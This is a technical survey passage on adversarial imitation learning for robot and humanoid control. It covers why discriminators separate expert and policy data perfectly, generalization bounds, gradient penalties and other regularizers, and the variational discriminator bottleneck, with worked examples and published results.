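Unlike a table, a neural network varies smoothly with its input, but smoothness alone does not prevent it from separating two datasets perfectly. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) considers real and generated data that lie in two closed, bounded regions with a gap between them. A smooth function can equal 1 on and just around the first region, 0 on and just around the second, and change only inside the gap. It classifies everything correctly and is flat at every data point. A finite set of demonstrations and a finite batch of policy steps meet this condition whenever they have no point in common.

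A second theorem covers data that lie on thin surfaces inside a larger space. Like two sheets of paper, such surfaces can cross only along a line, and practically no data points fall exactly on it. A perfect discriminator therefore exists here too, unless the surfaces line up exactly, which any small random shift would prevent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of mismatch that GAIL minimizes with an ideal discriminator, stays at its maximum of ln 2 however close the surfaces are.

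Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on an image generator. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even though the images were remarkably good after 25 passes.

The theorems prove that a perfect discriminator exists, but not that ordinary training reaches it. The second theorem may not even apply to a policy that adds random noise to every action, because the noise spreads its data in all action directions. A further result shows that the generator's learning signal vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection, but it concerns gradients passed back through the discriminator, which a policy never receives. With a reward of ln D, a policy's rewards can still differ when every score is near zero. For example, scores of 0.001 and 0.000001 give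 rewards 6.9 apart. That difference may be meaningless, because both scores already give a loss close to zero and training hardly affects which is higher.

### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, analysed both extremes for image generators. They first compared samples from a high-dimensional bell-shaped distribution with the distribution itself. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is ln 2, the maximum, for any finite number of samples. A discriminator with unlimited capacity would therefore measure a total mismatch even between a perfect generator and its training data.

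They then replaced this divergence with the neural net distance, the largest difference in average score that any network of a given size can produce between two sets of data. For a network with p parameters, about p/ε² samples are enough to estimate this distance to within ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The discriminator then generalizes, but the same result implies that it has a blind spot. A generator that only repeats about p/ε² stored examples is within ε of the true distribution by this measure, so no discriminator of that size can reliably detect the repetition. More real data does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

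In imitation learning, the corresponding failure is a policy that repeats a few of the expert's behaviours and omits the rest. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, describe this as mode collapse, in which the policy settles on a narrow set of movements that reliably fool the discriminator. The theorem shows only that a suitable set of examples exists, not that a policy will collapse in this way, and a robot cannot jump between stored states as an image generator can switch between stored pictures. The theorem also relies on the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to the function that a particular network has learned.

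### Bounds for GAIL itself

In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) extend this analysis to GAIL, where successive steps of a demonstration depend on each other. They define mismatch as the largest difference in average reward between expert and policy under any reward function in a chosen class. They prove that a small mismatch on the demonstrations implies a small mismatch with the expert's true behaviour, as long as the class is not too large. Its size is measured by the covering number, the number of functions needed to come within a set distance of every function in the class. The proof assumes bounded rewards, an expert whose behaviour soon becomes independent of its starting point, and a policy that is close to optimal for the training objective.

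For a typical network, the guarantee is too weak to use. Chen and colleagues' experiments used 500 demonstrations and a reward network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. Suppose that each demonstration had 1,000 steps and that all steps were independent, which is the most favourable case. The main term of their bound for neural networks would then be about 8, leaving aside an unspecified constant. Under the same assumptions, no two policies can differ by more than 2.8 on this measure, so the bound rules nothing out and can't show whether the network overfitted.

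They also compared this network with a version in which the first two layers kept their random starting values and only the last layer was trained. Across three simulated control tasks, the full network did slightly better, but its training was less stable and took longer.

A small mismatch is useful only if the reward class can express what matters in the task. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, include this condition in their bound:

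expert's return − policy's return ≤ c / (1 − γ) × (policy limit + estimation error + optimization error)

The policy limit is the smallest mismatch with the demonstrations that any available policy can achieve, and the optimization error is how far training stopped short of that minimum. The estimation error comes from finite data and grows with how well the discriminator class can fit random labels. The factor c measures the total weight needed to build the task's true reward from discriminators in the class. A richer class raises the estimation error but lowers c.

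The bound gives no useful guarantee for either toy discriminator, but for different reasons. A lookup table with values between −Δ and Δ can fit any labels on distinct points, so its estimation error is at least 4Δ however many steps the expert records. The mismatch can never exceed 2Δ, so the bound is useless. For a linear function of speed with limited weights, the estimation error shrinks with more data. But if the task rewards a steady speed, for instance through −(v − 1)², no sum of linear functions can express that reward. The theorem assumes that such a sum exists, so it gives no guarantee in this case.

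Many classes lie between these extremes. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a class can detect any difference, given unlimited data, if weighted sums of its members can approximate every bounded continuous function. Such a class can still be small enough to generalize. The drawback appears in c, because expressing a subtle difference may require very large weights, as when k was limited to 0.1 in the speed example.

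Xu and colleagues also varied the discriminator's flexibility in experiments on three simulated robots. A moderate gradient penalty, which limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its input, worked better than either no penalty or a large one. This fits the predicted trade-off, although a penalty can also help by stabilizing training. Their bound implies that removing layers should also help, but doing so made no significant difference. With few demonstrations, the bound is loose for any discriminator class. At 200 samples and 95% confidence, the part of the estimation error that does not depend on the discriminator class is 1.6Δ. The theory therefore explains why both extremes fail, but it can't be used to determine how flexible a particular network should be.

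### Pausing the policy to watch the discriminator

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured how trained discriminators behave in adversarial motion priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input, without actions. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk, stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, and kept training the discriminator. They recorded the discriminator's predictions over several independent runs of the fixed policy.

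The predictions varied widely, but less as the policy trained longer. The researchers' explanation is that the discriminator's output is arbitrary where there is neither expert nor policy data, and that a policy closer to the expert enters such regions less often. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because even a fixed policy moves differently from run to run, and a good discriminator should score different movements differently. Scoring the same movements with discriminators trained on different subsets of the demonstrations would have separated the two effects.

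Another of their tests avoids this problem by adding increasing amounts of noise to the expert's own data. The discriminator's average score fell as the data moved further from the original, as it should. But scores at any given distance varied widely compared with the average, so individual scores were unreliable.

Diwan and colleagues also repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's test. They paused the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator to separate the policy's movements from 74 recorded motion clips. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its scores for the policy's movements dropped to nearly zero. Perfect separation can therefore occur in practice in imitation learning, even with dozens of clips.

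AMP still learned to walk. Its average pose error was 0.51 m, the same as NEAR's. NEAR is the researchers' alternative, which learns a fixed reward from the demonstrations before the policy starts training. With only one clip, AMP did better than NEAR, with errors of 0.41 m against 0.66 m for a mummy-style walk and 0.58 m against 0.78 m for a spinning kick. The researchers suggest that scarce data hurts a classifier less because it does not have to model the expert's whole distribution. They do not settle why adversarial imitation works even when the discriminator perfectly separates policy data from expert data, but mention that the policy's changing data may help.

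Part of the answer may be that the discriminator normally never gets those 75 uninterrupted iterations. Each round trains it only briefly before the policy changes, so it stays far from its best fit, and short training limits its flexibility much as a cap on k does. This protection is unreliable because it depends on how fast the two networks learn. Li and colleagues report that discriminators often become overconfident early in training, especially in difficult tasks such as walking on rough terrain. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) notes that too weak a discriminator also hampers learning, and proposes limiting the information that the discriminator receives.

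### Starting from a better reward

A designer can also give the discriminator a better starting point. Many researchers have started GAIL from a cloned policy to save practice time, but the policy's performance usually drops as soon as adversarial training begins. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this drop to the reward, which still starts at random. In their bound on the gap between expert and policy, cloning reduces the error due to the initial policy but leaves the error due to the initial reward.

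Their method, CoPT-AIL, uses the cloned policy for both. The initial reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the cloned policy gives it. To justify this, they assume that the expert chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-term value. It follows that

ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + average V(next state)

where π is the expert's policy, r the true reward and V the expert's value function. Along an episode, each state's V appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out, except at the first state. The policy cannot influence the first state, so ln π and the true reward give the same difference in return between any two policies. The cloned policy's probabilities approximate the expert's, so their logarithm approximates a reward that is as good as the true one for comparing policies.

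With this start, the initial reward's contribution to the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/(K·N), where K is the number of training rounds and N is the number of demonstrations. A separate term for the finite number of demonstrations shrinks only as 1/√N, and neither reward pretraining nor more rounds reduces it. Pretraining can therefore shorten the early phase in which the reward is misleading, but it does not remove the limit that few demonstrations impose.

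The proof's guarantee also depends on how well cloning works, through a factor that measures how much more often the cloned policy visits a state than the expert does. If the clone drifts into states the expert never visits, this factor is infinite and the proof guarantees nothing. The initial reward is also unreliable in those states, because the demonstrations don't determine the clone's probabilities there.

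On eight simulated control tasks, pretraining only the policy was hardly faster than starting from scratch, and on two of them it was unstable. CoPT-AIL learned faster and more steadily, though each task had only three trials. The theory behind CoPT-AIL covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. Work on larger problems still has to limit the reward class. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a bound on the reward error that includes the class's covering number, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) also uses covering numbers in its analysis.

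## Smoothing the discriminator with gradient penalties and other regularizers

In the walking-speed example, one number set how steeply the discriminator's score fell away from the expert's speed, and a moderate limit on that number prevented memorization while still letting the discriminator tell the learner from the expert. In a neural network, the steepness depends on thousands of weights together, so designers limit it indirectly, most often with a gradient penalty.

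### How the gradient penalty works

The gradient of a discriminator at some input records how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of these rates, is the slope in the steepest direction. The gradient penalty samples a batch of inputs and adds the average of

λ · (gradient norm − k)²

to the discriminator's loss. Here k is the target slope, and λ sets how much a deviation from it costs. With k = 0, any slope costs something, so the discriminator becomes steep only where that improves its classification enough. With k = 1, the penalty pulls slopes towards 1 from both sides. The pull from below seems to matter little. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also tried penalizing only slopes above k, and their policies did about as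 well.

The penalty acts only at the inputs that the designer samples. The original version, from image generation, samples random points on straight lines between an expert sample and a policy sample. Many humanoid-control systems sample only expert data, with k = 0. To compare the two, suppose the logit is a − s(v − 1)², where v is the walking speed and s the steepness, so the slope at speed v is 2s|v − 1|. The policy walks at 2 m/s, and the expert's speed varies around 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05. With k = 0 and λ = 1, the penalty averages about 4s²/3 on the lines and 0.01s² on expert data. At s = 2 these are 5.3 and 0.04. The expert-only penalty therefore discourages steep changes among the demonstrations, where memorization would show, but barely restrains the discriminator just outside them. If the expert always walked at exactly 1 m/s, the expert-only penalty would be zero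 at any steepness, because the logit is flat at its peak.

Blondé and colleagues compared applying the penalty along the lines between expert and policy samples with applying it in clouds of random noise around the expert's samples or around the policy's. All three versions helped on almost every task, but the lines generally gave higher returns and steadier training. The researchers attribute this to the lines shortening as the policy approaches the expert, which keeps the penalty on the region between them, whereas the noise clouds stay the same size. They also found that k = 0 worked badly on the lines unless λ was very small. This makes sense, because a target of zero opposes the slope that leads the policy towards the expert.

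Papers also differ on which output's slope they penalize. Blondé and colleagues limit the slope of the probability D, while Orsini and colleagues limit the slope of the logit. The slope of D is D(1 − D) times the slope of the logit, so the two limits affect the reward differently. The table shows how steep the reward can get under each limit when the limit is 1.

| D | −ln(1 − D), limit on D | ln D, limit on D | −ln(1 − D), limit on logit | ln D, limit on logit |
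|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Early in training, D is near zero for most of what the policy does. Limiting the gradient of D then keeps GAIL's reward smooth but leaves ln D almost unrestricted, which Blondé and colleagues suggest is why ln D did poorly in their tests. Limiting the gradient of the logit keeps both of these rewards smooth, as well as the logit reward. The same λ will have a different strength in the two kinds of penalty.

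### Why smoothing restores guidance

Suppose all the expert's data lie at one point, the policy's data lie at another point a distance d away, and the slope of the logit cannot exceed 1. The two logits can then differ by at most d, and the loss is lowest when they are d/2 for the expert and −d/2 for the policy. D at the policy's point is 0.08 when d is 5, 0.38 when d is 1 and 0.49 when d is 0.1. Without the limit, it would be 0 at all three distances. The slope limit therefore makes D a rough measure of distance, so the policy receives more reward as it gets closer to the expert.

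Smoothness matters most for off-policy learners, which reuse stored data from earlier policies to reduce practice time. According to Blondé and colleagues, an overfitted discriminator produces narrow peaks of reward at the demonstrations. The critic learns from its own predictions, so it reproduces these peaks, and the policy then overfits to them. A learner that sums the actual rewards from a long stretch of an episode is less vulnerable, because a single peak contributes little to the total.

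Smoothing the critic directly does not replace smoothing the reward. Blondé and colleagues added small random changes to the actions in the critic's training targets, which they show is roughly equivalent to penalizing the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Their training still failed without a penalty on the discriminator.

### Spectral normalization and the ordinary regularizers

Spectral normalization limits the network itself, whereas a gradient penalty checks slopes only at sampled points. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input, so no layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the activation functions between layers don't magnify differences either, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is at most 1 everywhere.

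Mixup trains the discriminator on weighted sums of an expert sample and a policy sample, with weights ε and 1 − ε, and labels each blend as expert with probability ε. The discriminator has to change its output gradually between the two samples, because a sudden jump would give most blends the wrong output.

Dropout sets a random selection of inputs and hidden values to zero at each training step, which prevents the discriminator from relying on any single detail. Orsini and colleagues obtained the best results by dropping 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden values. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every update, and smaller weights make the discriminator's output change more gradually as its input changes. The best coefficient was 10, far above the usual values in supervised learning, but the software multiplies it by the learning rate, so at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ each update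 shrinks the weights by only 0.03%.

The entropy bonus lowers the discriminator's loss when its outputs are uncertain. It adds

λ · (D ln D + (1 − D) ln(1 − D))

to the loss, a term that is smallest at D = 0.5. At the best weight that Orsini and colleagues found, 0.03, it is a very weak restraint. For an expert sample that the discriminator can separate perfectly, the derivative of the total loss with respect to the logit x is (1 − D)(0.03 · D · x − 1). This is zero only at x ≈ 33, where D differs from 1 by less than one part in a hundred trillion. The bonus prevents infinite confidence but allows the discriminator to become as certain as it would ever need to be.

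The positive-unlabeled loss, which Xu and Denil proposed for imitation learning, does not treat every policy sample as a negative example. It assumes that a share η of the policy's samples are as good as the expert's. It estimates the loss on the remaining, truly bad samples by subtracting the expected contribution of the good ones:

η · expert average of (−ln D) + policy average of (−ln(1 − D)) − η · expert average of (−ln(1 − D))

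Minimizing this separately for each state-action pair gives D = η · E / P, where E and P are the expert's and the policy's densities, as long as P is larger than η · E. With η = 0.7, the best value in the same experiments, a policy that matches the expert perfectly gets D = 0.7 everywhere, instead of the ordinary loss's 0.5. If P is smaller than η · E, the loss falls without limit as D approaches 1, so one version of the loss stops the estimated negative part from falling below a set floor. This version did better than the one without a floor on simulated walking and running, but much worse on hand-manipulation tasks.

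### Is a penalty necessary?

Blondé and colleagues concluded that the gradient penalty is both necessary and sufficient for off-policy adversarial imitation. They trained policies on simulated robots with ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 steps, and used k = 1 and λ = 10. Without the penalty, the policies collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding randomized labels for the expert data to spectral normalization helped considerably more, but the policies still fell far below the expert. With the penalty, the policies came close to the expert, and randomized labels helped hardly at all. The inverted double pendulum, the easiest task, was the only one without a large gap.

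They restrict the claim to off-policy learning and to their computing budget. When they repeated the test with on-policy GAIL, which trains only on fresh data, policies reached top performance without the penalty. Adding the penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah and sped it up on Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid.

The much larger study by Orsini and colleagues also used mostly off-policy learners and nearly the same amount of data (11 demonstrations with every 20th step kept), but it reached a different conclusion. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, policies performed excellently without an explicit regularizer, and adding one helped little or not at all. Regularization mattered on the humanoid and hand-manipulation tasks. Across all ten tasks, spectral normalization performed best, while the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay performed equally well and only slightly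 worse than it. The ranking was the same with the best settings for each regularizer.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the two groups chose their other settings. Blondé and colleagues kept one configuration and switched the penalty on and off. Orsini and colleagues varied dozens of settings at random and found that the discriminator's learning rate, the size of its weight updates, interacts strongly with the regularizer. The best rate was 10⁻⁶ with no regularizer, with the entropy bonus, and with the positive-unlabeled loss. That is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. With the other regularizers, performance was not very sensitive to the rate, and 3 × 10⁻⁵ worked best. They suspect that very slow learning acts as a regularizer when nothing else constrains the inside of the network. In Blondé and colleagues' configuration, the penalty may have been the only thing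 preventing perfect separation.

The same interaction could explain the conflicting results for the positive-unlabeled loss. The loss failed on every task Blondé and colleagues tried, but Orsini and colleagues found it among the best methods with human demonstrations after tuning the learning rate for it.

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the two studies complement each other. They argue that dropout and weight decay also limit slopes, though less directly, so their success fits the view that the discriminator must be smooth. This is a fair point about the regularized runs, but the claim that an explicit penalty is necessary still doesn't hold, since the unregularized policies also succeeded on the easier tasks.

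The practical case for a regularizer is stronger than these results suggest. Orsini and colleagues selected settings using the simulator's task reward. People who use imitation learning usually have no such reward, because otherwise they could train the policy on it directly. When there is no task reward to tune against, a regularizer that works over a wide range of learning rates is more useful than an unregularized discriminator that works only at the right one.

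### Human demonstrations need more regularization

Regularization helped more on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, than on the same tasks with demonstrations from trained agents. Smaller discriminators and lower discriminator learning rates also worked better with the human data. Orsini and colleagues infer that human idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit. For instance, a person may pause before acting, so the same state appears many times with no movement and only once with the movement that matters. A discriminator can then identify the demonstrations by their pauses without learning how the task is done.

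The positive-unlabeled loss did better than spectral normalization on both tasks. A gradient penalty with k = 0 was significantly better than one with k = 1 on hammering, but slightly worse on most other tasks. These scores measure task success, not closeness to the demonstrator. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the average human demonstration scores 1, the best hammering policy scored 5.55. The researchers suspect that some of the human hammering demonstrations had failed, so the regularizer that scores best here may be the one that lets the policy depart from poor demonstrations.

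More regularization cannot fully make up for information missing from the demonstrations. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) trained policies from demonstrations that recorded the expert's states but not its actions. Regularizing the discriminator could improve the results when they also chose a suitable measure of mismatch between the policy and the expert, but the policies still performed significantly worse than the expert on tasks with many state variables.

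### What a slope limit guarantees

If the slope of the logit is at most 1, moving the input a distance of 0.1 changes the logit by at most 0.1. The odds, D / (1 − D), therefore change by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. This limit is useful when the policy differs from the expert by a small, harmless deviation, but it is a problem when the small deviation matters.

Suppose a robot arm has to grasp a cup. The designer scales each input to have a standard deviation of 1, and the gripper's height varies by about 10 cm, so an error of 1 cm is a distance of 0.1. The expert's grasp scores D = 0.9. If the policy closes the gripper 1 cm too high and misses, the discriminator must still give the miss a D of at least 0.89. With the reward −ln(1 − D), the missed grasp gets at least 2.21, compared with 2.30 for the expert's. The discriminator can penalize the miss later if its inputs include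 the cup's position, because the cup stays on the table while the expert's cup rises. If its inputs describe only the arm, the policy can continue with an empty gripper and keep getting nearly full reward.

Changing λ fixes this poorly, because a steeper discriminator would also penalize harmless errors of 1 cm. Changing the inputs is more precise. If the designer multiplies the gap between gripper and cup by ten, 1 cm becomes a distance of 1, and the odds can differ by a factor of 2.7. A contact sensor that switches from 0 to 1 has a similar effect. For the same reason, input scaling interacts with the regularizer. Orsini and colleagues found that this interaction was strong in some environments, such as Ant, and that the best scaling method differed from task to task.

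A slope limit prevents narrow spikes. For D to rise from 0.01 to 0.99, the logit has to rise by 9.2, so with a slope limit of 1 the two inputs must be at least 9.2 apart. A tiny change in a motor command can no longer make obviously wrong behaviour look perfect to the discriminator. However, the limit still allows broad hills, which a policy can climb more easily than it can find a spike.

Even with a gradient penalty, the discriminator's score may keep rising beyond the expert's data. Suppose the policy walks at 0.5 m/s, the expert walks at 1 m/s, and the discriminator learns a logit that rises by 1 for every additional 1 m/s. This logit separates the two, and its constant slope satisfies a gradient penalty with k = 1. Neither the policy nor the expert has data above 1 m/s, so training doesn't lower the score there. At 5 m/s, the discriminator's odds that the behaviour is the expert's are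 55 times those at the expert's actual speed. The policy can keep increasing its reward by running faster until the discriminator trains on the new behaviour and labels it as the policy's.

A gradient penalty also doesn't limit the slope everywhere. It is only a term in the discriminator's loss, so training can leave a steep slope in place if that reduces the rest of the loss enough, and it applies only at sampled points. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that no penalty on small batches can ensure smoothness over the whole space of states and actions. A policy that explores away from the lines between its old samples and the expert's may reach places where the discriminator is still steep. Spectral normalization has the advantage here because it constrains the weights, so its limit holds for every input. It still allows high rewards for behavior that is close to the expert's but wrong, and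 rewards that keep rising as the policy moves away from the expert's data.

The effect on the critic is also weaker than published theory suggests. Blondé and colleagues give a bound on how steep the true long-term value can be when the reward's slope is at most δ. In an environment where the state never changes and the reward is δ times the state, their bound on the value's slope is about 7δ at a discount factor of 0.99. The true slope is 100δ, because the return adds up the same reward over an effective 100 steps. The proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which is not valid here. A smooth reward still leads to a smooth value if the environment does not magnify small differences too quickly. Grasping and walking do magnify them, since a difference of a centimetre can affect whether a cup lifts or a foot slips.

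### How humanoid controllers use the penalty

In 2026, many humanoid controllers that use adversarial motion priors (AMP) routinely include a gradient penalty. *ADP* trains its discriminator by squared error, with a target of +1 for reference movement and −1 for the policy's, and adds a penalty with k = 0 on the reference data only. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for humanoid boxing, with about 14 minutes of recorded human movement. *DAMP* (2026) also includes a weighted gradient penalty when training humanoid walking. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes gradient penalties and limits on the logit as optional additions to AMP.

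These papers add the penalty to stabilize training but offer little evidence of how much it contributes. The experiments in *ADP* vary the discriminator's inputs, and Yin and colleagues remove the whole imitation reward in their comparison, so neither isolates the penalty's effect. Yin and colleagues rely on separate rules to prevent exploitation of the boxing reward. A hit counts only if the fist moves fast enough relative to the robot's own torso and both the fist and the opponent's torso register contact. With simpler contact rewards, robots often push or lean on the opponent.

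Tuning λ cannot make up for an input that the discriminator lacks, and the results of *ADP* show how much the inputs matter. After a sideways push, a policy trained with an ordinary AMP discriminator, which takes joint positions and velocities as input, regained its walking speed but swayed by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds. *ADP* replaces these inputs with the velocity of the robot's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the contact forces and whether each foot touches the ground. The resulting policy survived 91.4% of pushes. Removing only the foot-contact signal, with the same reference data and reward weights, reduced survival to 30.5%.

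A gradient penalty also doesn't ensure varied motion. Yin and colleagues give mode collapse as a reason for using one, but Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, describe mode collapse as a weakness of AMP. *T-GMP* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross varied terrain, warns that standard AMP can merge distinct walking styles into one. The discriminator in *T-GMP* has a gradient penalty but also receives a map of the local terrain, so that it can detect when a style does not fit the ground.

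### An order for tuning

The designer should hold back a few demonstrations and then adjust one thing at a time:

1. Choose and scale the inputs. Any difference that decides success, such as contact or the gap between gripper and object, should be a distance of about 1 or more.
2. Start with a small discriminator. A single hidden layer worked best in the experiments of Orsini and colleagues, and their best overall configuration had 64 units.
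3. Add spectral normalization, or a gradient penalty on the logit with λ = 1, sampled between expert and policy data. Set the discriminator's learning rate to about a tenth of the policy's. An on-policy learner on an easy task may need neither regularizer, so an unregularized run is worth including.
4. If the held-back demonstrations score much lower than the training ones, lower the learning rate in steps of about three, and only then strengthen the regularizer or add dropout.
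5. If clearly different behaviours get nearly the same score, weaken the regularizer. If only near misses score too well, return to the inputs.
6. With human demonstrations, also try k = 0 and the positive-unlabeled loss, the latter with η = 0.7 and a learning rate near 10⁻⁶.

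## Limiting the information the discriminator receives

A gradient penalty limits how fast the discriminator's score changes with its input, so its effect depends on how the designer scales each input. This is awkward for camera images, where the designer rarely knows which of thousands of pixel values matter. Peng and colleagues instead proposed the variational discriminator bottleneck (VDB), which replaces the input with a noisy code and limits how much information about the input the code can carry. They call GAIL with this bottleneck VAIL.

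### From input to noisy code

The first part of the discriminator is an encoder, a network that turns an input into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. During training, the software draws each number from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a classifier computes D from the code alone. In Peng and colleagues' motion experiments, the code had 128 numbers and the classifier was a single linear unit, so the logit was a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant.

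Noise alone limits very little. If the encoder puts the expert's codes near +1,000 and the policy's near −1,000, random variation of size 1 never mixes them up. The bottleneck therefore penalizes codes for departing from a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the code's distribution to the prior. For each number in the code, it is

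½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the code is pure noise.

The KL divergence, averaged over equal amounts of expert and policy data, is an upper bound on the mutual information between input and code, which is how much the code reduces uncertainty about the input. This is because the average equals the mutual information plus a second, nonnegative divergence from the overall distribution of codes to the prior. These quantities are measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

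The designer sets a budget, I_c, and trains the encoder and the classifier together to minimize

cross-entropy + β · (average KL − I_c)

The multiplier β sets the price of information, and the software adjusts it after every update:

β ← max(0, β + α · (average KL − I_c))

The penalty weight β rises while the codes contain more information than the limit allows and falls while they contain less. Peng and colleagues used a step size of α = 0.00001, so if the codes stay 1 nat over the limit, β takes 10,000 updates to rise by 0.1.

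The policy's reward is −ln(1 − D(μ)), where D(μ) is the discriminator's output for the mean code μ instead of a random one.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the code is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder centres the expert's codes at +1 and the policy's at −1. The penalty is then ½ · 1² = 0.5 nats for both the expert and the policy. This is an upper bound on the mutual information, which is only about 0.34 nats, so the bound is about 0.16 nats too high.

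The two bell curves overlap. The best classifier guesses "expert" whenever the code is positive, and it is right 84% of the time. Its logit is 2z, where z is the code, so D is 0.12 at the policy's mean code. The table compares this with codes placed closer together and further apart. The last column shows how much the reward rises when the policy's mean code moves a tenth of the way towards the expert's.

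| Centres of the codes | Average KL (nats) | Best accuracy | D at the policy's mean code | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.32 | 0.05 | 62% | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.12 | 0.057 |
| ±2 | 2 | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

With a large information budget, the discriminator is nearly always right, but a small improvement in the policy adds almost nothing to its reward. With a very small budget, even the expert's code receives little more reward than the policy's. The intermediate budget gives the policy the most guidance here.

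The accuracy possible under a given budget also depends on how narrow the encoder makes the codes. Codes centred at ±0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.61 use the same 0.5 nats and allow about 90% accuracy. Perfectly separating two equally common classes requires ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a discriminator with a smaller budget cannot do it on the training data, even if the expert and the policy have no data point in common.

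Computing the reward from the mean code makes the discriminator look more certain than it was in training. In the example, D averages about 0.22 over the policy's random codes but is 0.12 at the mean code. The difference is harmless here because the reward still has a usable slope.

The bottleneck limits how far apart the codes lie, but not how steeply they change with the input. A tiny change in the input can still move the mean code from −1 to +1. A gradient penalty discourages such jumps, so the two methods complement each other. Peng and colleagues combine them, penalizing the gradient only at expert samples because penalizing it at policy samples as well worked worse.

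### Results on motion imitation

In the main experiment, a simulated humanoid learned to copy recorded human movements, each from a single clip of about 100 samples. The budget was 0.5 for every movement. The table gives each method's average joint rotation error, in radians, over three training runs.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
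| GAIL with noisy inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by half or more on every movement except running, which GAIL already did well. Adding the gradient penalty helped most on the dance, where the combination beat the hand-designed reward. On the backflip, the combination had a higher error than the bottleneck alone, but the standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.13, so three runs are too few to tell which is better.

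These errors depend on both how accurately the policy follows the motion and whether the character falls. When the character's torso touched the ground, the episode ended and every remaining step counted as an error of π, the largest possible. A policy that follows the backflip to within 0.1 radians but falls with a fifth of the episode left would have an average error of about 0.7, close to GAIL's result.

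The discriminator's design also affected the results. Its weights changed with the phase of the movement, a number that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. GAIL with this discriminator had a backflip error of 0.74, compared with 1.33 for an earlier adversarial method with a standard network. Both GAIL and VAIL used the new design, so the comparison between them is still fair.

Peng and colleagues also recorded the discriminator's accuracy while the policy learned the dance. Under GAIL it soon became nearly perfect, even with noisy inputs. A noisy code without a budget slowed this but did not prevent it. With the budget, accuracy settled at about 80%. However, limiting accuracy is not enough to make a good reward. Sohm and colleagues paused their discriminator's training based on its accuracy on policy samples, and the agent still played Klask badly.

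Fixing β instead of adjusting it gave worse results. When β was too small, the policy performed no better than under GAIL. A large β sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. This fits the example, since the separation between expert and policy shrinks as the policy improves, and a β that suits the start of training can be too high later.

In a harder test, a two-dimensional character had to learn to run by imitating a video, and the discriminator received only 64 × 64 pixel images. The character learned to run with VAIL, but not with GAIL or with a reward based on the average difference between pixels. VAIL's discriminator responded mainly to coherent patches around the character, while the responses of GAIL's discriminator were less structured. The video was an animation rendered from a reference motion, so the experiment did not test footage of real people, in which lighting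 and background would also differ from the simulation.

### Later tests and current use

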